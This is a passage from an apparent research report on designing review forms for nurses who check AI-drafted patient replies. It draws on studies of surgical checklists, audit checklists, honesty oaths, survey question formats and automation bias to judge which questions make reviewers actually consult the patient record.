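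Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts that someone might send to an AI, not the AI's outputs. Some prompts meant the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

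The errors tended to go in one direction, so they did not average out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so the less consistent raters were more permissive. For the clinic, this would be the more harmful direction, because a permissive reviewer sends the faulty reply.

Consistent ratings aren't necessarily accurate. A rater who gave every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent and would look very strict. Raters who score near the top of the scale also have less room to disagree with themselves, which may explain some of the link between consistency and strictness. At the clinic, by contrast, the most lenient reviewer, who ticks yes every time, would be the most consistent.

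Ghafouri and colleagues also report that their raters' inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation between raters. This agrees with the Dutch surveys, where shortcuts were not confined to any particular group. If a clinic gave its nurses an attention check, it would probably catch very few of the careless approvals.

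It is less certain how much of this applies to a wrong dose. Ghafouri and colleagues expect ratings to be sounder when one reply is clearly better than another, and they worry mostly about value judgements. A nurse who compares the dose in the draft with the dose in the record isn't constructing a preference, but one who scores "It is safe to send" without looking is acting much like the person who scored "Hello".

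### What should happen at the clinic

If the theory applies to reviewers, the clinic's starting form should fail in particular ways. The clinic could check for these failures by logging which screens each nurse opened and when they made each tick, and by including some drafts with known errors. The cut-offs below are judgements about what would be convincing, since no study supplies them.

1. Nurses will often tick "It fits the patient's record" without having opened that patient's record. If the log shows that they opened it before 95% of those ticks, strong satisficing is not the main problem. Weak satisficing could still be, because a nurse can open a record and barely read it.

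2. Nurses will answer the statements as a block. Suppose a draft correctly explains how to book a flu vaccination, but the record shows that the patient had one last week. The draft is accurate and harmless, and only the third statement is false. Satisficing predicts five yeses from most nurses. If most of them say no to the third statement and yes to the others, they are judging each statement separately and the prediction is wrong.

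3. Reversing a statement will reveal which shortcut is at work. The clinic could give half its nurses, chosen at random, "The draft conflicts with the patient's record" in place of the original. Nurses who agree out of habit would then flag more drafts, including sound ones, perhaps by around ten percentage points. Nurses who have learned which answer sends the reply would tick no just as quickly as they used to tick yes, and the share of flagged drafts would hardly move. Careful nurses would produce no change either, so a flat result would rule out a large acquiescence effect without clearing anyone of carelessness.

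4. The time that nurses take will stop depending on how much there is to check. A reply about medication should take longer than an equally long reply about parking, since only the first requires a look at the record. Satisficing predicts that this difference will shrink over the first few weeks. If it is as large after two months as it was in the first week, nurses are probably still looking things up.

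5. The form will not make nurses any better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. If half the nurses use the form and the others have a single "approve" button, the gap between catch rate and false-alarm rate should be about the same in both groups. A gap that is wider with the form, by more than chance would explain, would refute the prediction that matters most to the clinic. It would then have good reason to keep the form, even if the other four predictions had come true.

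## What mandatory forms and signatures did in other professions

The clinic's most important prediction is that the form will leave nurses no better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction in operating theatres, scientific journals and audit firms, where people have long had to complete checklists. None of these people were reviewing a machine's output, so the results apply only roughly to the clinic. But the studies cover real patients and real frauds, and several had a comparison group.

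### Surgical checklists

The best-known safety form in medicine is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which dates from 2008. It has 19 items and requires three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, the team should confirm aloud such things as who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Unlike the clinic's nurse, who answers silently and alone, the surgical team answers in front of colleagues.

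*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), the first large study of the checklist, followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals around the world introduced it and 3,955 patients afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

The hospitals did much more than hand out a form. Each had a local project leader, and the researchers told that leader where the hospital's care was falling short, helped train the staff and visited in person. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which could by itself have prevented many infections. Even with the checklist, staff carried out all six of the basic safety measures that the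 researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34% before.

Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied, although complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist.

A much larger study of the checklist followed in Ontario, Canada, which from July 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the checklist with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering about 216,000 operations. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate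 barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't prove that the checklist does nothing, though people often cite them as proof. They do rule out anything close to the halving of deaths in the first study.

### Was the checklist useless or unused?

Many of the checklist's supporters blamed its failure in Ontario on how hospitals had used it. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, who thought the checklist had likely failed because it "was not actually used".

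Four other critics, two of whom had led the Toronto part of the WHO study, made a similar case in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* They pointed out that nobody audited the hospitals' compliance figures, and argued that three months was too soon to look for results. One of them, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's hospital, remembered that colleagues had to remind some surgeons repeatedly to take the checklist seriously. The critics also thought that including day surgery, where deaths are rare, had hidden a benefit for sicker patients. But Urbach and colleagues had already looked at inpatients separately, and the drop in deaths in that group, from 1.71% to 1.58%, could also have been due to chance.

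Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that few of their critics had considered that the checklist might not work. Many of its items had been standard practice in North American hospitals for years, so there was less for it to improve. They had also used the same before-and-after method as the studies their critics admired.

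The two sides were still arguing in 2019, in a *BMJ* debate titled *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that gave hospitals a lot of help using the checklist. Deaths among non-surgical patients showed no such fall. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme and did not fall elsewhere in the state.

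Urbach and his co-author Justin Dimick replied that hospitals that finish a voluntary programme were probably already better at improving, and that South Carolina as a whole saw no effect. They also noted that the only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths. Haynes and Gawande did not dispute that the checklist's effect is hard to separate from that of the training.

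The death rates can't show who is right, but an organisation that relies on completed forms should be worried either way. If Leape is right, hospitals recorded nearly perfect use of a checklist that their teams were not using. If Urbach is right, the teams may well have used it, but it made little difference. In both cases, the province could not tell from the 98% figure whether its patients were any safer.

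### What teams recorded and what they did

Leape's explanation is plausible, because researchers who watch operations find that teams skip much of the checklist. In Colorado, over 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had adopted it. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) had operating-room staff observe 854 operations at ten hospitals without the teams' knowledge. Before the first cut, teams confirmed the right patient and procedure at least 95% of the time, but they introduced themselves in only 30% of operations and discussed the expected blood loss in 19%. Skipping these steps was probably sensible in some cases, since people who work together every day don't need introductions and patients lose little blood in a routine hernia repair.

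In a Copenhagen study, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the electronic records, where a nurse ticks off the checklist's 28 items. On average, the nurses had recorded 89% of the items as done, but the researchers saw teams do 47%.

Part of the gap arises because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right point in the operation, so not all of it represents false ticks. They report that staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the patient's oxygen monitor but hardly ever said so. Teams also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the final check.

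Other ticks are harder to excuse. Nurses recorded the closing check in 42 operations, but the video showed it in only 36, so at least six of the recorded checks did not happen when they should have. Nurses recorded team introductions in 43 operations, but the videos showed them in only three. The most reliable item was the patient's identity, which teams confirmed aloud before the first cut in all 45 operations, just as the nurses recorded.

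| Item | Recorded as done | Seen on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the first cut | 45 | 45 |
| Site of the operation, before the first cut | 45 | 34 |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 40 | 10 |
| Team introductions | 43 | 3 |
| Sterile surgical field | 40 | 0 |

The Copenhagen nurses could leave boxes empty, and in 14 of the operations they left many of the opening items blank, mostly those about the anaesthetic. A manager can ask about a blank, though it doesn't prove that the team skipped the check. If the software had required a tick in every box before continuing, as the clinic's form does, the record would have shown 100% completion and a manager would have had no blanks to ask about.

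*Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes audits of 136 operations in Graz, Austria. On two occasions, auditors saw the person running the checklist tick items nobody had answered, and on two others that person both asked and answered the question. Once, somebody mentioned a mismatch about where the operation was to take place, and the team carried on with the checklist anyway. In eight other cases, a team did the opening check properly but failed to record it. Paperwork can therefore understate the checking as well as overstate it, though overstatement seems to be the bigger problem, judging by the Copenhagen figures.

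### A checklist that nobody compared with the paper

Surgery has only a little randomised evidence, but scientific publishing has a large trial. The ARRIVE guidelines list what scientists should report about animal experiments, such as how they assigned animals to groups and how they chose the number of animals. For *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) worked with the journal *PLOS ONE*, which randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts either to its usual process or to one that required authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the manuscript page that dealt with each item. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

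The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored them against the 38 parts of the guidelines without knowing which group each one was in. No manuscript met all 38. The typical manuscript met 37% of the relevant parts without the checklist and 39.5% with it. Only the description of how the animals were kept improved by more than chance would explain, appearing in 74% of manuscripts in the checklist group and 52% in the other group.

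That one success may show what a form can improve after the work is done. An author can add the type of food and the lighting schedule to a finished manuscript in a few minutes, but can't add a sample size calculation that nobody did. The clinic's form could similarly lead nurses to fix a missing greeting but leave the dose unchanged.

The journal also didn't strictly enforce the requirement. If authors ignored two requests for the checklist, it processed their manuscript anyway. This happened with 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group, and leaving them out made little difference to the results. More importantly, neither the journal nor the researchers compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so it isn't known how many authors gave page numbers for things that weren't there and how many admitted a gap.

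Asking for a page number is better than asking for a tick because a reader can check the page, but the trial suggests that this helps little if no reader does. Hair and colleagues concluded that making a checklist "mandatory" without checking compliance has little or no effect.

The Nature journals had better results with a shorter checklist, which authors had to complete while revising their papers rather than when submitting them, which is when *PLOS ONE* had asked. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change on four measures against bias, including random assignment and blinding. The share of animal studies that reported all four rose from zero to about one in six, but hardly changed among similar papers in other journals. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical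 biomedical research*, a smaller comparison of 80 papers in *Nature* and *Cell*, found that reporting of three such measures improved at least three times as much in *Nature*, which had a mandatory checklist, as in *Cell*.

Neither comparison was randomised, and *Nature* was pushing for better reporting in other ways at the time. But although authors revising a paper for *Nature* have a strong reason to satisfy its editors, about five in six animal studies still left out at least one of the four measures.

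### Fraud checklists that made auditors less suspicious

Auditors have a task much like the clinic's, since they look for a rare and serious problem in documents that mostly seem fine. Their firms have often given them lists of "red flags", warning signs that a company's managers may be committing fraud.

Karen Pincus tested a questionnaire listing warning signs of fraud in *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud* (1989). Auditors assessed the risk of fraud in two cases, one with fraud and one without, and only some of them used the questionnaire. It made no difference to their assessments in the case without fraud. In the fraud case, the auditors who used it did worse, because they rated the risk lower than the others did. This is roughly equivalent to a review form that lowers the catch rate without reducing false alarms.

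Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found much the same in a study of 69 auditors, based on a real fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued. Auditors who worked through a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without one. They also found that auditors given a standard list of audit procedures planned less effective tests for finding the fraud than those who had to design their own.

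A checklist could have this effect if most of its answers are reassuring. An auditor who has answered "no" to 30 questions about warning signs may feel that the company has passed, even if the thirty-first answer is alarming or the real sign isn't on the list. The clinic's form could mislead an honest nurse in the same way. A nurse who has read a reply with the wrong dose can truthfully answer yes to "I have read the draft", and so has already begun agreeing before reaching the statement about the record.

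Auditors seem to benefit from questions that make them connect the evidence. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a University of Georgia dissertation, describes an experiment in which auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when a prompt told them to link the red flags to the goals of the company's managers, which they could not do by ticking boxes.

### Signatures and honesty oaths

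The clinic's fifth statement, "I take responsibility", works like a signature. For several years psychologists believed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, before answering, than if they sign at the bottom. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported this effect in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, with evidence that included two laboratory experiments and a field study in which customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Government agencies began moving signature lines to the top of their forms.

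In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) reported that signing first made no difference in six new experiments. The team included all five original authors. Five of the experiments, with 4,559 people in total, tested the idea in new ways, and the sixth repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

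So the clinic has no reason to move its fifth statement to the top of the form. But these experiments compared signing first with signing last, so they don't show whether a promise of honesty is better than no promise.

Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they earned money, reported their income and paid tax on what they reported. Most of them first took one of the oaths, and a comparison group took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one cut evasion nearly in half. The other 11 had no clear effect.

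Wording therefore matters a good deal, but neither experts nor laypeople identified the most effective oaths when the researchers asked them to predict the results. If a clinic lets its lawyers choose the most solemn sentence, it has little reason to expect that sentence to work best.

An oath also can't make people report what they don't know. The players knew their income and were deciding whether to lie about it, but a nurse who hasn't opened the patient's record doesn't know that the dose is wrong. An oath might do more for a statement about the nurse's own conduct, such as "I compared the dose with the medication list", because a nurse who hadn't done so would know that it was false. The players took their oath only once, though, and it may not work as well the hundredth time in a day.

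### A reason that colleagues could read

The best evidence that a required answer can improve decisions comes from American primary care. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics can't cure. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

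One of the three measures tested was a form with a single question. When a doctor tried to prescribe an antibiotic for one of these infections, the software prompted them for a written reason, with a notice that it would appear in the patient's record under the heading "antibiotic justification note", where colleagues could read it. A doctor who left the box empty could still prescribe, but the record would then show "No justification given". The question disappeared if the doctor cancelled the prescription.

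Over 18 months, the share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in the practices that used the prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, where doctors had received only some education about the guidelines. After allowing for the decline in the control practices, Meeker and colleagues credited the prompt with a reduction of about seven percentage points. Without a control group, they might have credited it with all 18. A clinic that introduces a form and sees its error rate fall could easily credit the form with too much of the decline.

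Seven points is still a large effect for one text box. Antibiotics don't help with these infections, so fewer prescriptions meant better decisions, a stronger result than better documentation alone.

However, the trial doesn't show that the doctors thought harder. Some may have reconsidered, while others may simply have found it easier to cancel than to type. Either response was good for the patient because the easier choice was also the right one. At the clinic, the easier choice is to send the reply. The effort each answer takes affects which answer people give, so making nurses fill in a text box before they can object to a draft would discourage them from objecting.

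The effect also depended on the prompt staying in place. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) found that in the year after the prompt was switched off, inappropriate prescribing rose from about 6% to 10% in the practices that had used it. In the control practices it fell from 14% to 12%, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The doctors evidently had not formed a lasting habit. The trial also tested regular emails telling doctors how their prescribing compared with that of their best-performing colleagues. A year after those emails stopped, however, the doctors who had received them were still prescribing fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the control group.

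### When having to justify a decision helps

In their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that having to justify a decision makes people think more carefully only in special circumstances. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. It also helps if people don't know the audience's views.

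When people know the views of the audience they must explain a decision to, they tend to adopt those views instead of forming their own. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend the decision they made. In both cases they may write a fluent justification without having weighed the evidence.

The clinic's form gets most of this wrong. Its nurses know that "yes" is the welcome answer, and they see the statements only after reading the draft. Nobody asks how they reached their verdict unless a patient is harmed, and then people will care mainly about the outcome. Adding a box for reasons would not fix these problems, because nurses could fill it with the AI's reasoning, much as the policy analysts repeated their agent's points.

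The antibiotic prompt didn't fully meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions either. Doctors saw it after they had already chosen to prescribe, and they could guess that their colleagues would disapprove. They may therefore have been conforming to their colleagues' views, which worked because the colleagues were right. A clinic could use the same pressure to conform if its senior staff visibly valued a well-founded objection more than a fast reply.

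Accountability can also reduce automation bias, at least in a laboratory. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from trusting the aid. The clinic's nurses, unlike those students, have little reason to expect anyone to look at how well they have done.

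### What separated the successes from the failures

No study changed one feature of a form at a time across these professions, so any list of what made some forms work better is a judgement from a handful of cases. The clearest pattern is that forms worked better when someone other than the person answering was likely to notice a bad answer. The antibiotic doctors wrote for colleagues who would read the record, and the first hospitals to try the surgical checklist had a local leader and researchers measuring their care. By contrast, *PLOS ONE* did not examine its checklists, and Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance. But an audience isn't sufficient, since the Copenhagen teams had one in the room and still left out about half the items.

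What the form required also mattered, though probably less. A doctor had to write a reason for a specific prescription, and the auditors in the Georgia experiment had to connect specific facts. Both are harder to do without thinking than ticking a general statement. But the ARRIVE checklist also required something specific, a page number, and had very little effect, so I would not expect a better question to make a form effective if nobody reads it.

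The successful forms also made it easy to do the right thing. Doctors could cancel a prescription with less effort than justifying it took, and three of the first hospitals to use the checklist changed where they gave antibiotics so that patients were more likely to get them on time. Ontario required hospitals to report on the checklist but did not require formal team training.

Finally, people had to answer while they could still change the outcome. This is the only condition the clinic's form already meets, because the nurse ticks the boxes before the reply goes out.

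## Choosing the questions and when to ask them

Better questions might get more of the clinic's nurses to open the patient's record before they answer, but the *PLOS ONE* trial suggests that wording alone may have a limited effect.

### Asking for a value instead of a yes

"It fits the patient's record" states a conclusion for the nurse to accept or reject. A question such as "What dose is the patient taking now?" names the property that matters and requires the nurse to supply its value. Survey researchers call the first format agree/disagree and the second item-specific.

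Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, analysed experiments in which European Social Survey respondents answered the same question in two formats, about an hour apart. One question was how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. The item-specific version offered answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". In one agree/disagree version, the statement was that doctors "usually" do this, and in another, that they "rarely" do.

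Each version got a quality score, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in opinion:

quality = reliability × validity

Reliability is the share of the variation that isn't random, and validity is the share of that non-random variation that reflects people's opinions rather than their reactions to the format. Across 14 countries, the item-specific version averaged 0.74, compared with 0.37 for "usually" and 0.20 for "rarely".

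Besides inviting acquiescence, the agree/disagree format adds a step. Once people have worked out how often doctors discuss treatments, they have to convert that into a degree of agreement, which they do in different ways. Disagreement is also ambiguous. Saris and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" might be miserable, or might be happy all the time and object to "generally". At the clinic, a no to "It is accurate" could mean that the draft contains a dangerous dose or a misspelt street name, and whoever picks up the rejected draft has to find out which.

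Item-specific questions did not always score higher. When the question was whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, the item-specific version scored 0.21 and the "usually" version scored 0.48, probably because people don't know what their doctors leave out. A nurse who hasn't opened the record also lacks the knowledge to answer, whatever the question's format. These scores measure how well a question captures opinions people already hold, so they aren't evidence that an item-specific question makes anyone look something up.

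### Ticking problems or answering every item

The clinic could replace its statements with a list of possible problems, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, and tell nurses to tick any they find. This would be quick, but a nurse who finds no problems and a nurse who never looks would both leave the list blank.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared the check-all format with one that requires a yes or no for every item. In 16 comparisons, university students ticked an average of 4.1 items per question in the check-all format and answered yes to 5.0 in the yes-or-no format. In the web surveys, which recorded response times, the yes-or-no format took two and a half times as long on average.

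Students spent some of that extra time clicking "no". But those who spent longer than average on the tick-what-applies questions marked 5.6 items, while the faster ones marked 3.7 and favoured items near the top of the list. The faster students had probably stopped considering the items carefully before they reached the bottom.

MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports that the differences found in later studies ranged from almost nothing, in one of the firm's own surveys, to 24%, in a 2015 study by Nicolaas and colleagues. The Pew Research Center has adopted a policy of requiring people to answer every item.

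The clinic's form already requires an answer to every item, but a yes means the draft is fine. If answering item by item makes people say yes more often, the clinic would do better to word the questions so that a yes means there is a problem, as in "Does the draft leave out anything the patient asked about?" Nurses would then probably flag more drafts. It's unclear whether they would flag the right ones, because nobody could check which of the students' extra ticks were true.

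### When the reviewer cannot tell

A nurse who looks for the current dose and can't find it has no truthful answer on the clinic's form. "Yes" would be unfounded, and "no" would mean that the draft contradicts the record, which the nurse doesn't know either.

Adding a "cannot tell" option may not reduce the number of unfounded yes answers. When Smyth and colleagues added "don't know" or "neutral" to two yes/no questions, the new option did not reduce the number of yes answers. On one question, about being a sports fan, it mostly replaced no answers. If nurses behaved the same way, "cannot tell" would mostly replace rejections, and the nurses who tick yes without looking would continue to do so.

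A "cannot tell" option is worth having for facts that may be missing from the record, because otherwise even a careful nurse would have to guess. Choosing it has to stop the reply from being sent, or it would soon become the most convenient answer on the form. It also can't create a lot of extra work, or nobody would choose it. The option should be worded as a finding that a colleague can check, such as "The record shows no current dose," because a nurse could answer "don't know" without having searched.

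Nurses don't need a way to opt out of questions they can answer from the draft itself, such as whether it answers everything the patient asked. The form can require an answer to these.

### Questions that habit cannot answer

An attestation question helps the clinic only if the honest answer would be different for a faulty draft than for a sound one. "I have read the draft" does not help, because a conscientious nurse can truthfully say yes in both cases.

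Asking for a fact is better, but reviewers can easily supply some facts without checking. If the nurse can see the draft while filling in the current dose, the quickest way to answer is to copy the dose from the draft. The date the dose last changed is harder to fake, because the draft probably doesn't mention it.

| Question | Can the nurse answer from the draft alone? | Would an honest answer help expose the wrong dose? |
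|---|---|---|
| Have you read the draft? | Yes | No |
| What dose does the draft give? | Yes | No |
| What dose is the patient taking now? | Yes, by copying | Yes, if the nurse looks it up |
| When did the dose last change? | Usually not | Yes, because it leads to the latest entry |

A quoted passage can serve the same purpose when the evidence is a letter or a consultation note. The nurse pastes in the sentence that supports the draft, and software confirms that it is in the record. This rules out invented quotations, but a nurse could still choose a poor one, such as last year's prescription. Somebody also has to look at the answers, or the quotations will fail as the *PLOS ONE* page numbers did.

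If software can compare the nurse's date with the record, perhaps it could also compare the draft's dose with the record and spare the nurse the question. The clinic should let software do this check where it is reliable. People are more useful for finding facts in free text and for deciding whether an entry still applies.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, built a review procedure around evidence. The accountant records an estimate and the evidence for it before seeing the AI's estimate. The AI's answer then appears with each claim linked to its source. Before signing a conclusion, the accountant has to rate their agreement with the AI on a seven-point scale and say what evidence only one of them consulted and where their reasoning differs.

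The question about evidence is the one worth borrowing, because a truthful answer depends on what the accountant looked at. The agreement scale uses the format that did badly in the European surveys. Huang and colleagues also warn that a link supplied by an AI is not verified evidence. When they had software search banks' annual reports for 18 figures, it ranked the right page first for 13 and in the top three for all 18, but someone would still have to read the table on the page to confirm the figure.

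Huang and colleagues have not tested the procedure on accountants, and they acknowledge that mandatory verification may "become ceremonial". The case for questions that require evidence is therefore based mostly on reasoning about how people answer, with some support from the finding that auditors identified more fraud risks when a prompt made them connect the facts.

### Naming assumptions and asking "what if"

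The experiment closest to the clinic's situation tested two kinds of question on people reviewing AI-written plans. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

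Every participant first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another group had to identify the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and the control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

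Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting a plan or draft with a planted error as overreliance. People who named assumptions did this least, and people who answered "what if" questions did it most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V = 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Neither group differed reliably from people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore suggests that asking people to name assumptions leads to less overreliance than asking "what if" questions, but not that either works better than a "Proceed" button alone.

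Combining the questions brought no measurable benefit, although people rated the combination more helpful than either question alone. The paper's abstract says people found "what if" questions more helpful than naming assumptions, but the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred naming assumptions and four preferred "what if" questions. The clinic shouldn't choose its questions by asking nurses which ones they like.

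The results also contradict each other. In the raw results, the group that named assumptions judged the AI's work most accurately. In an appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the same group is the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group. The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. The researchers may have reversed the coding of right and wrong answers in one of the analyses. Until this is resolved, the advantage of naming assumptions is worth investigating but not established.

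The interviews suggest how a question could work. People who had ignored the plan went back to read it because they had to answer a question about one of its steps, and many also reopened the source material. At the clinic, getting the nurse to reopen the record would be most of what a question needs to do.

### What code reviewers do with checklists

*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports one of the best-known experiments on what helps programmers find faults in one another's work. In the experiment, 48 graduate students looked for faults in written descriptions of what a program should do, which are closer than code to the clinic's drafts. Students with a general checklist found no more faults than students with no set method. Students who each followed a procedure for finding one class of fault found more, and they were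 no worse at finding other faults.

Braz and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with code in *Less is More*. They asked 150 people, mostly experienced developers, to review a code change that contained a security flaw. Telling reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the flaw. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection, even when the checklist was tailored to the flaw.

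Checklists may still help with some code. In *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?* (2022), Gonçalves and colleagues found that a plain checklist helped more with a complex review, while a step-by-step checklist helped more with a simple one. But they found no strong overall link between guidance and performance, and most of their participants had little reviewing experience.

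These experiments favour telling people what to look for over giving them more boxes to tick. "Check the dose against the medication list" directs the nurse to a specific comparison, while "It is accurate" covers the whole draft without drawing attention to any part of it. Reviewers also need easy access to the evidence. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed. If the medication list is four screens away, the clinic should move it next to the draft before blaming its nurses.

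### Answering before the draft appears

So far the nurse has read the draft before answering anything. This is *dependent verification*, in which the reviewer sees the AI's answer and judges whether it is right. In *independent verification*, the reviewer works out an answer from the source first, then compares it with the AI's. A nurse who looks up the dose before opening the draft can't copy the draft's dose or be swayed by it.

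Independent verification succeeds only if the reviewer gets the right answer and keeps it:

catch rate = chance that the reviewer's own answer is right × chance that the reviewer keeps it when the AI disagrees

Suppose every serious error at the clinic were a wrong dose, and nurses misread the record 5% of the time. If nurses always kept their own answers, they would catch 95% of the errors. If they deferred to the AI's answer half the time, they would catch 47.5%, and if they always deferred, they would catch none.

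Always keeping the first answer would be a mistake too. On an average day, the nurse would correctly disagree with 2.85 faulty drafts and wrongly disagree with 4.85 sound ones, so most disagreements would come from the nurse's errors. It therefore makes sense for the nurse to go back to the record after a disagreement, and the form should make this easy.

The best-known early evidence for answering first comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They recruited 199 people online, showed them photographs of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it chose the wrong ingredient to remove.

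Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others used one of three versions designed as *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes people think before accepting a suggestion. They either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away chose the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. People with cognitive forcing did so 27% of the time, but people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions.

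The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI gave bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they may have done a little worse when it was right, which would be the equivalent of more false alarms at the clinic.

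The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy thinking hard clearly improved at choosing both ingredients, from 2% to 11%. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance. The people who most liked and trusted the version they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose the design based on the nurses' satisfaction.

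### Why people give way after answering first

A trial with medical staff, published in November 2026, is much less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict first. The others gave their own verdict, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

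The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy after seeing the AI's verdicts fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed.

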